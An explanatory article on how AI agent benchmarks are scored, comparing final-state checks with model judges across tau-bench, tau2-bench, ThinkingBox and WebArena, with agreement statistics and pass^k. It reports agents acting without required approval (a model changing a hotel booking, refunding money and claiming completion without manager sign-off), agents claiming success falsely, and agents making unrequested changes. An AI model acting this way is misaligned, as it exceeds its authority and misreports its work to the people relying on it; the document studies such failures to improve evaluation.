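# Scoring AI agents: checks of the final state compared with model judges

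## What it means to score an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by looking up an order in a shop's database, clicking through a website, editing a spreadsheet or writing to a customer. Researchers and companies test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. Judging success is harder than on a multiple-choice exam, where it takes one comparison, because two agents can reach the same result in very different ways and an agent can claim to have succeeded when it didn't.

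Two ways of scoring an agent's run have become common. In one, a program compares what the agent changed with a result that the task's author specified in advance. In the other, a second language model reads a record of the run and judges whether the agent succeeded. The two methods can use different evidence and make different errors, so a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

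### One attempt and what it leaves behind

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer service. In one task, a language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to be told the saving either way. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should choose the return, which saves $54.04, over the exchange, which saves $41.64.

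An agent that handles this well identifies Davis, looks up the order, works out both savings, tells Davis the two figures, waits for a yes and files the return. Once the conversation ends, a grader can look at three things.

The *final state* is what the environment contains when the attempt ends. Here that is the shop's database, where Davis's order now has the status "return requested" and every other order is unchanged. The agent's *answer* is what it told the customer, which should include both figures. The *trajectory*, which many engineers call a trace or transcript, is the full record of the agent's observations, reasoning, actions and messages, in order. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes a browser agent's trajectory as *o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, *o*ₙ, where *o* is an observation of the browser, *a* is an action and *r* is the agent's reasoning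 for choosing that action. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a similar form for agents that call tools, with a goal, then steps that each contain a thought, a tool call and the tool's response, then a final reply.

These three kinds of evidence can conflict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Conversely, the database may be correct even though the agent told the customer the wrong price. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might also file a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database exactly as a careful agent would have left it. An attempt that reaches the right final state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user on the way is a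 *corrupt success*.

A score can measure *outcome*, whether the agent reached the goal, or *process*, whether the steps it took were right and permitted. Papers use these terms differently. Anthropic uses "outcome" for the final state itself, while the "outcome judge" in Mohammadi's experiments receives only the customer's request and the agent's reply, not the final state.

### Programs and models as graders

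A *state check* is a program that compares the final state, or a required answer, with what the task's author fixed beforehand. The *goal state* is the final state that the author has annotated as correct. For Davis's task, the check compares the final database with the goal state and searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The result doesn't depend on how many orders the agent looked up or how it otherwise worded its messages to Davis. It still depends on human judgement, because somebody had to word the task so that exactly one final database is right.

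A *model judge* (also "LLM-as-judge") is a language model, with or without vision, that receives a task and evidence about an attempt and returns a verdict. Its instructions often include a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are scored separately and then used to determine the verdict or a partial score.

A judge's input matters as much as the choice of model. Mohammadi calls this input the *view* and defines a judge as something that maps a view of a trajectory to a verdict. A view can be the request and the final reply, or every step. Lù and colleagues describe others, from a bare list of actions to a summary of the history written by another model. If two attempts look identical in a given view, a judge that receives only that view cannot tell them apart, however capable the model. For example, a judge cannot determine whether the agent waited for a yes from only Davis's opening request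 and the agent's closing message. It could do so from the full trajectory, though it might still overlook a missing yes.

Programs can also read trajectories, for instance to verify that an agent called a certain tool, and a developer can show a model judge the final database. The methods differ in whether the verdict comes from a comparison fixed in advance or from a model's reading of the evidence.

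### The word "reward-free"

A state check is *reward-free* in the sense that its score doesn't depend on a reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score new outputs) or on any other model's judgment. A model can still influence the run. In τ-bench, for example, a language model plays the customer, but it doesn't score the attempt.

Terminology is not settled. Yao and colleagues call the score from their programmatic state check a "reward", the term in reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error) for the number an agent gets for what it does. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses "reward-free" for the opposite method, in which a model judge reads the trajectory and may not query the environment's programmatic check.

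Two further meanings of "reward-free" are unrelated to grading. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), an agent explores an environment before anyone specifies a reward, then computes good behaviour for whatever reward functions are given later. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) uses the term for direct preference optimization, a way of training language models to follow human preferences. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) defines such methods as training the model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

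### Counting a grader's mistakes

Researchers usually judge how good a grader is by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. In an example with 100 invented attempts at tasks like Davis's, we will treat the reviewer as right for now.

| | Reviewer: success | Reviewer: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Grader: fail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

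The nine failed attempts that the grader scored as successes are *false passes*. The one success that it scored as a failure is a *false fail*. *Precision* is the share of attempts scored as successes that really were successes, here 90 of 99, or 91%. *Recall* is the share of real successes that the grader scored as successes, here 90 of 91, or 99%. The grader and the reviewer agree on 90 of the 100 attempts.

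The grader did not catch a single failure. Its results look respectable because it passed nearly every run, and nearly every run was good.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain chance here with a pair of unfair coins. Each grader tosses a coin that lands on "pass" as often as that grader in fact passes attempts. The grader's coin says pass 99% of the time and the reviewer's 91%, so the two coins would agree with probability

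*p*ₑ = 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.902.

With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement, kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.900 − 0.902) / (1 − 0.902) ≈ −0.02.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means slightly worse than chance.

Suppose the grader still makes ten mistakes, but the two graders now agree on 45 passes and 45 failures. Agreement is still 90%, but kappa rises to 0.80, because chance alone would now produce agreement only about half the time. Precision falls from 91% to 83%, even though the grader in this second example is plainly better at telling successes from failures. Precision depends heavily on the share of attempts that succeeded, so a precision figure from one set of attempts does not carry over to another with a different success rate.

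Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all labels fall in one category. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels but had an overall kappa of 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, citing a 1990 description of the paradox by Cicchetti and Feinstein. Both papers report an adjusted version, PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus one. PABAK avoids this problem, but it can be high even for a grader that misses every failure. The grader in the table caught none of nine failures and has a PABAK of 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) treats PABAK as an aid to reading kappa, not a substitute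 for it. It also describes measuring agreement separately for each category. In the table, this gives 95% for successes and 0% for failures, a pair of numbers that is harder to misread than any single one.

Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on how the score is used. Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass certifies a broken agent, while a false fail only requires a retry. Their main measure is therefore the *false-pass rate*, the share of real failures that the grader passes, which is 100% in the table. Lù and colleagues put precision first because developers who train a new agent on the "successful" attempts do not want failures among them. The case for focusing on false passes is less clear on a public benchmark, because false fails can push a good agent below a worse one.

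False fails also accumulate when a benchmark requires consistency. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues proposed, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds in all three of three attempts with probability 0.75³, about 42%. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good attempts at random, even a flawless agent would have a measured pass^8 of 0.95⁸, about 66%.

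### What a pass is evidence of

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for people who build such tests, separates two conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet. *Outcome validity* holds when a positive result indicates that the agent did the task. *Task validity* holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Either condition can fail, and a positive result reliably shows that the agent has the ability only when both hold.

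Outcome validity could fail in Davis's task. A message with the words "you would not save $41.64" would pass the check because it contains the required string, even though it misinforms the customer. A message that gives the sum as "54 dollars and 4 cents" would fail even though it is correct.

A task can lack validity even when the check works correctly. Suppose a customer demands a return that the shop's rules forbid. The goal state is the unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes, and its pass is no evidence that it can apply the rules. An agent that could otherwise complete a task can also fail because a website's rate limit blocks it. A better grader can fix outcome validity but does much less for task validity, since fixing that usually requires somebody to rewrite the task or change what counts as success.

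Even with both links intact, a score is evidence only about the properties that somebody checked. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) adopts the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. A pass on Davis's task supports the claim that this return went through. It is weak evidence that the agent should be put in charge of a returns desk, and no evidence that the agent is polite.

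### Human reviewers as the yardstick

The table treated the reviewer as right, and most studies of graders have to do the same. Human review is still the usual standard because an expert can recognise a valid solution that the task's author did not foresee, and can weigh outcome and process together. But it is slow. In *Counsel* (2026), people checking the errors that model judges had flagged needed about 20 minutes for each τ-bench trajectory and 30 for each data-analysis trajectory. At that pace, reviewing one attempt at each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks would take one person about 38 hours.

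Longer runs are harder for people to label. The failed web-search attempts in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and its annotators started from a language model's suggestions about where the errors lay. They checked every suggestion and could discard any of them, but the suggestions still influenced where they looked, so human labels of this kind may be less independent of model judgement than they seem.

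Reviewers also disagree. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students looked for the step where long failed runs first went wrong. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40% of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38%. People agree more often on the easier question of whether a run failed at all. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label some of their attempts, the two experts agreed on whether the attempt succeeded in 89.3% of cases. This limits what comparing a grader with one expert can show, because a grader that agrees with the expert about 90% of the time may already be about as consistent as a second expert.

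Yao and colleagues argue for comparing databases rather than relying on human judgements, which they consider subjective and noisy. But some of that noise comes from the tasks. Anthropic advises benchmark builders to write tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to refine any task the experts could not pass themselves.

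## How τ-bench compares the final database with the right one

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The scoring rule fits on one line, but it gives sensible results only because of the work that went into preparing each task.

### What a task consists of

The shop and the airline each have their own databases. The shop's databases hold 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's hold 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read or change them only by calling tools, which are Python functions that either look something up, such as the details of an order, or write a change, such as a cancellation. The shop has seven tools that write changes, and the airline has six. The same call on the same data always has the same effect.

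The agent also receives a policy document with the company's rules. The tools enforce some of these rules. For example, if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules depend on the agent. The airline's policy restricts when a customer may cancel an economy ticket, but the cancellation tool doesn't check whether the cancellation is allowed, so an agent that ignores the rule can still cancel the ticket.

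The score can detect only some rule violations. An agent cannot break a rule that the tools enforce. If it cancels a ticket that it should have left alone, the final database shows the mistake, but the database does not show whether the customer agreed to a return before the agent filed it.

The language model that plays the customer (GPT-4 in the original experiments) follows a written instruction that the agent is not shown. The model receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so the same task produces many different conversations. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and the agent may take at most 30 actions.

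Finally, each task has an answer key, also hidden from the agent. It lists the correct write actions and, for some tasks, facts that the customer needs to hear. The key for Mei Davis's task contains one write action, which returns the water bottle and sends the refund to a particular credit card. It also lists the two savings as required strings. Because the tools are deterministic, running the listed writes on a fresh copy of the database produces the goal state.

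### The scoring rule

The score for one attempt is

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output.

The first factor, *r*_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state and 0 otherwise. The second, *r*_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every required string and 0 otherwise. The score is the product of the two, so an agent that fails either check gets zero.

Here is the rule applied to some of the ways in which Davis's conversation could go:

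| What happens | *r*_action | *r*_output | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent quotes both savings, gets a yes and files the return | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but it first looks up every pet bed in the shop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but Davis asks several questions before agreeing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent quotes both savings and files the return without waiting for a yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It files the return but rounds the savings to "$54 and $42" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
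| It files the return but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It quotes both savings but files the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It quotes both savings but refunds a different payment method | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It does everything right, then also changes Davis's address | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It quotes both savings, then transfers Davis to a human | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's steps affect its score only if they change the final database. In another task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop allows one exchange per order, so the agent has to put both items into a single call. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged one item first and could then no longer exchange the other. This mistake in the order of steps left the database wrong, so the agent scored 0.

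A score of zero doesn't show why the agent failed. To find out, Yao and colleagues read 36 runs in which the GPT-4o agent had failed a retail task through its own fault. In about 55% of them, the agent filled in a tool call wrongly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it handled only part of a longer request.

### The condition that only one outcome is right

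Comparing the final database with a single goal state is fair only if the policy and the customer's instruction together allow exactly one right outcome. Otherwise, an agent can produce a different but equally acceptable database and score 0.

In Davis's task, the limit of one return or exchange and the wish to save the most money determine what the agent should file. Where a refund should go is less certain, because the policy allows either the original payment method or a gift card the customer already has, and the instruction doesn't mention payment. The outcome is therefore guaranteed to be unique only if Davis has no gift card on file.

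Yao and colleagues describe avoiding ambiguity in the instruction as the main difficulty in writing tasks, and give an unspecified payment method as an example. They wrote a first version of the instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the trajectory, fixed any ambiguity, and repeated this until they were certain that none remained. They could then copy and edit the agent's actions to make the answer key, which was easier than writing it from scratch. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected all the ones that the agent rarely or never passed.

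That last step is a sensible way to find answer keys that are wrong or too narrow, because even a good agent will keep failing those tasks. It is much less useful for finding tasks that are too easy to pass, because even careless agents pass them and nobody has reason to examine a task with a high success rate. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one particular agent may have introduced bias.

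The procedure missed some errors in the tasks. A manual check of 40 failed GPT-4o runs in the shop found that four came from a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instruction, which was then fixed. Errors are more common in the airline tasks. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or specification, and Sierra has since released corrected tasks under the name τ³-bench.

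### What a score of 1 leaves open

Yao and colleagues write that *r* = 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. It is not sufficient because an agent can get *r* = 1 and still act wrongly, for example by not waiting for a yes, as in the fourth row of the table. It is necessary only when the task has one right outcome and the required strings are the only acceptable way to state the facts.

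Yao and colleagues defended the scoring rule anyway, arguing that it was fast, faithful and already hard for the models of the day. The last reason has weakened. When the best agent failed about 39% of shop tasks, a few undetected breaches among its passes mattered less than the detected failures. Now that agents pass more than 80%, such breaches could make up a larger share of the remaining problems. Yao and colleagues also suggested adding checks by a language model that the agent had followed certain rules.

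The τ-bench paper also reports results with the policy document removed from the agent's instructions, which give some idea of how much rule-following the score measures. GPT-4o's success rate in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that common sense was enough for most of the tasks it passed. At the airline it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline's rules are harder to guess (for instance, the number of free bags depends on both membership tier and cabin class), and many of them determine what the agent should write to the database. Passing an airline task is therefore better evidence than passing a shop task that an agent can apply written rules.

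### Estimating pass^k

The simulated customer behaves slightly differently each time, so an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Estimating pass^k, the chance that the agent passes all k attempts, therefore requires running the task repeatedly.

Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of those attempts, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* that can be drawn from *n*. In C(*c*, *k*) of those groups, every attempt is a success. The estimate for the task is the share of groups that are all successes, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks:

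pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

This estimate is unbiased. If the agent succeeds on the task with probability *p*, all the attempts in a group of *k* independent attempts succeed with probability *p*^*k*, so the expected share of groups with only successes is also *p*^*k*. The more obvious estimate, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, is too high on average when *k* is 2 or more.

The older measure *pass@k*, from research on code generation, is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds. It counts the groups that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1:

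pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times, and *k* is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the attempts and 15 ways to choose four of the successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The obvious estimate, 0.75⁴, would be about 0.32. Pass@4 is 1.0 because only two attempts failed, so any group of four includes at least one success.

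The right metric depends on whether someone can discard the bad attempts. A programmer can run unit tests on four versions of a function and keep the one that works, so pass@4 is reasonable there. It isn't reasonable for an agent that cancels airline passengers' flights, because the airline can't run a cancellation four times and keep the best result.

Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average pass rate. An agent with a 61% chance of passing each task would have a pass^8 of about 2%, while one that always passes 61% of the tasks and never passes the rest would have a pass^8 of 61%. In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61% of shop tasks on average and had a pass^8 of just under 25%, so it evidently passed some tasks reliably and many others only some of the time.

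### τ²-bench, where the customer acts too

In τ-bench the customer can only talk. But when a phone stops working, support staff often have to get the customer to do something to it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone.

In one task, a customer called John Smith reports that the phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, setup functions turn on airplane mode and dislodge the SIM card. Only Smith can fix these problems, by turning airplane mode off and reseating the card. In a run printed in the paper, the agent looks up Smith's account but never writes to a database. It asks about airplane mode, has Smith turn it off, and, when there is still no signal, suggests reinserting the SIM card, which works.

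The check for this task uses an *assertion*, a statement that must be true of the final state, instead of comparing whole databases. The assertion here is that the phone's service status is "connected". Barres and colleagues allow four other kinds of check: τ-bench's database comparison, its search for required information, a search for particular actions in the trajectory, and plain-language conditions on the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. A task can combine different kinds of check, but the telecom tasks use only assertions about the state.

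With assertions, a task doesn't need a single right outcome, because any final state in which the phone works passes. Assertions also make tasks much easier to verify. Each telecom task combines small faults, and each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it and assertions that test for the fix. A program can therefore create the faults, apply the fixes and confirm that the task is unsolved before the last fix and that all the assertions hold after it. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of faults this way and kept a balanced sample of 114.

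A drawback of assertions is that they check only what someone thought to include. If the agent restored Smith's signal and also switched on data roaming for no reason, the phone would still be connected and the attempt would pass. In τ-bench's shop, by contrast, an unnecessary change to the database makes the score 0.

Barres and colleagues also measured how often the simulated customer makes mistakes. The final state depends on both the customer and the agent, so an agent that fails because the customer asked for the wrong thing gets the same 0 as one that misread the policy. Two annotators reviewed each conversation. In the shop, 40% of conversations contained some error by the customer, and in 12% the error made the task impossible to complete. The rates were similar for the airline (47% and 13%) and much lower for telecom (16% and 6%), where the phone's tools limit what the customer can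 do and report.

### ThinkingBox and side effects

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) begins with a traveller who asks for a hotel room away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox runs agents in simulated workplaces to catch failures like this one. The benchmark built on it has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

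Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, so nothing left over from an earlier attempt can affect it. When the conversation ends, the system extracts the *side effects*, meaning the changes the run made to the stored records, and runs a set of checks on them. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the verdict as a product,

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ,

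in which each check *c* gives 1 or 0 and may use the final state, the side effects and the trajectory. As in τ-bench, one failed check is enough to fail the attempt. For the hotel room, one check compares a hash of the final records (a short code computed from their entire contents) with the hash of the correct ones, which also include a support ticket marked as solved.

τ-bench searches the agent's replies for an exact string, which works for "54.04" but not for a warning that a quiet room is subject to availability, which can be worded in many ways. To check for that warning, ThinkingBox instead asks a language model one narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. Only 30 of its 507 tasks have such a question, and all 30 also require the records to be right.

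Li and colleagues say that τ-bench only partially supports "side-effect checks". That rating seems too low for the original shop and airline tasks, where an extra change to the database fails the task because the final database has to match the goal state exactly. It fits the telecom tasks of τ²-bench better. Extra changes are a problem in practice. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that on a newer set of banking tasks, many models carry out the expected actions correctly and then do something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card.

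A state check can test whether an agent had permission to act if the task is designed so that obeying the rule and breaking it lead to different records. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room anyway, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveller the change was done. The check catches this because an agent that follows the rule leaves the booking and payments unchanged. In Davis's task, by contrast, a careful agent and a hasty one leave identical databases.

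Kundu and Milletari then used the verdict as a training signal. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the same model left the traveller's booking untouched in all 20 attempts, and the number of benchmark tasks it passed 20 times out of 20 rose from 38 to 107. Training of this kind would not similarly push an agent to follow a rule that the checks cannot detect.

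Benchmark designers disagree about whether to check an agent's steps as well as the final state. Microsoft argues against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because an agent might reasonably read the support ticket first, skip a redundant lookup or retry after a temporary error. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), which has 555 customer-management tasks, is stricter. Depending on the task, it may check the agent's actions, their arguments and order, its reply, the records it should have changed and "protected" records it should not have touched. Checking the order can catch a missing approval even when the final records look right, but it can also fail an agent that completed the task legitimately in a different order.

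Running every ThinkingBox task 20 times shows the difference between pass@k and pass^k. With *n* and *k* both equal to 20, pass@20 is the share of tasks that the agent passed at least once, and pass^20 is the share it passed every time. In Microsoft's first set of results, GPT-5.4 passed all but 45 of the 507 tasks at least once, but only 128 (25%) every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same pass rates on single attempts, at 37.9% and 37.7%. But Kimi passed more tasks at least once (84% against 70%), while Opus passed more every time (13.8% against 3.2%).

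### Scores in 2024 and since

GPT-4o was the best model in the original τ-bench results. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was some way behind on the retail tasks, with 44.2%. By 2025, according to Sierra, the best models had passed 80% on those tasks. In 2026 leading models routinely exceed 80% on the airline and telecom tasks as well. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, listed GPT-5.1 first in its τ²-bench airline table with 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host a model rather than to measure the models' abilities.

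Sierra's banking tasks are harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them. The score still depends on whether the right changes reach the database. Results on these tasks and on ThinkingBox are well below those on the older domains:

| Tasks | Model | Single attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (8 attempts) |
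| τ-bench airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | |
| Sierra's banking tasks, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| Sierra's banking tasks, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| ThinkingBox, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because they use different numbers of attempts. Even so, Claude Opus 5 passed nearly half of the ThinkingBox tasks 20 times out of 20, whereas two years earlier GPT-4o passed fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks eight times out of eight. Searching for documents is only part of the difficulty of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave agents the relevant documents directly, the best result at the March release was still about 40%.

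## How WebArena and desktop benchmarks check answers, pages and files

τ-bench can compare a whole database with the right one because its shop and airline are small simulations. That is much harder on a working website or a desktop computer. A site may log every visit, and an application may rewrite its settings each time it closes, so two correct runs would rarely leave identical disks. Benchmarks for web and desktop agents therefore check only selected parts of the final state, such as a page address, the text of a post or a cell in a spreadsheet. For each task, somebody has to decide which parts matter and write code that finds them.

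### WebArena's websites

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of websites, which anyone can run on their own machines: a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of GitLab (a site where programmers share code), a content manager for running an online store, and a map of the northeastern United States. The agent starts logged in as a particular user, such as a shopper with more than 35 past orders.

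Live websites would make results hard to repeat, because their content changes and some block automated visitors. WebArena's sites instead run in Docker containers, which package a program with its data. After a run that changed a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a fresh one, which takes a minute at most.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with slots to fill in. Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, one template produces both "Fork metaseq", which requires copying one code project, and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which requires copying every project Facebook has.

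### WebArena's five evaluators

Some tasks ask for information. For these, a function *r*_info(*â*, *a**) compares the agent's answer *â* with a reference answer *a**. Two people worked out each reference answer separately, and a third decided when they disagreed. Other tasks ask the agent to reach a page or change something on a site. For these, a function *r*_prog(**s**) examines **s**, the states that the site passed through during the run. Zhou and colleagues give an example of each kind of check:

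| Evaluator | Task | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" |
| Required strings | Find the name and email that go with a phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match | Compare walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh | GPT-4 finds the answer equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
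| URL check | Show the merge requests assigned to me | The browser's address is GitLab's list of merge requests for this user |
| Page program | Post a question about whether I need a car in NYC | The newest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

Exact match suits answers with a standard form, but it would reject the correct answer "The customer is Samantha Jones" if the reference were just "Samantha Jones". Searching for required strings allows any wording, but a search for "Sean Miller" would also pass an answer that lists every customer in the shop, including him. *TimeWarp* (2026), a later web benchmark with similar matching functions, adds a check for strings that must *not* appear.

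The URL check works because many websites indicate in a page's address what the page shows. For example, the address of the merge-request list ends with the name of the user whose requests it shows. But an exact comparison of addresses would fail an agent that reached the same list at an address with an extra setting, such as a sort order.

For the question about the car, the page program finds the address of the user's latest post, opens that page and runs a line of JavaScript to extract the post's text. It then checks that the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC". Zhou and colleagues call the code that finds the relevant content a *locator*. Depending on the site, a locator may query the database, call the site's programming interface (API) or pick an element out of a page.

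Like the assertions in τ²-bench, this program misses unwanted changes elsewhere, so an agent that also deleted one of the user's old posts would pass.

Some WebArena tasks are impossible. For example, one asks for a shop's phone number, which the shop's website doesn't give, so the right answer is "N/A". These tasks test whether an agent makes things up, but they also reward giving up. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible, it got 78% of the impossible tasks right but gave up on 55% of the possible ones. Without that instruction, its score on the impossible tasks fell to 44%, but its overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%.

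### The model judge inside WebArena

WebArena scores agents mostly with programs, but 82 of its 812 tasks need GPT-4 to grade the answer. The grading prompt instructs GPT-4 to help a teacher mark a student's work. GPT-4 receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. It returns "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns a point.

Checking an answer this way is much easier than judging a whole run, because the model is given the right answer and not the trajectory. In 49 of the 82 tasks the answer is a date or a length of time, so GPT-4 only has to recognise that, say, "2:58" and "2h58min" mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 900 dates and 900 durations in various formats, and it made no mistakes.

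There is less evidence for the other 33 tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. Even so, a model that checks an answer against a key is unlikely to be a major source of error in the benchmark overall.

Other teams have used different judges. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for browsers, desktops and phones, reports a WebArena evaluation in which five GPT-4.1 judges vote on whether the final output is correct. Two WebArena scores can therefore depend partly on different graders. *TimeWarp* relies much less on models. Programs can check 229 of its 231 goals, and it has separate functions for matching numbers and lists.

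### What WebArena Verified changed

WebArena's evaluators fail some correct runs. When Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed runs on a 165-task selection by hand in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, the agents' success rates rose by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

In their 2025 paper *WebArena Verified*, Amine El Hattami and three colleagues, working with the software company ServiceNow, aimed to make the scoring more reliable while keeping the original websites. They audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired evaluators that didn't fit their tasks, and changed how the scoring works.

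**Comparing values by type.** Task 108 asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023, and the correct counts are 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. A search for the string "5" would also match "15", and it wouldn't show which month the number belongs to. In the worked example in ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent returns a list of months and counts, with only some of the month names abbreviated. The evaluator converts each value to a standard form for its type, so that "Jan" becomes "january" and 12 becomes 12.0, and then compares the whole list with the reference. It also converts dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates to standard forms. This comparison replaces both the substring search and the GPT-4 judge.

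The agent has to return its answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. One field records whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page. Another records either success or a specific error, such as "not found" or "permission denied". The original benchmark used "N/A" for all of these errors.

ServiceNow gives an example of a false pass that this prevents. A task asks for some data, and the agent opens the page that contains it but never reports it. The original check passed this run because it covered only the page. The new check fails it because the agent reports navigation when the task called for retrieval. The extra field could also cause false fails, since an agent that finds the right data but mislabels its action gets no credit. ServiceNow believes current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, but choosing the right label is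 a slightly different skill.

**Checking requests instead of pages.** *WebArena Verified* says it verifies the site's backend state in tasks that change something. In the released software, the evidence for this is usually a network record, a log of every request the browser sent and every response it received. For the task "Open my todos page", the evaluator looks for a request to the address ending in "/dashboard/todos". For tasks that change something, it can also check the data the browser submitted. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* lists the settings for these checks, including one for ignoring parts of an address. A task's author could use it to keep a harmless sort order in the address from failing a correct run.

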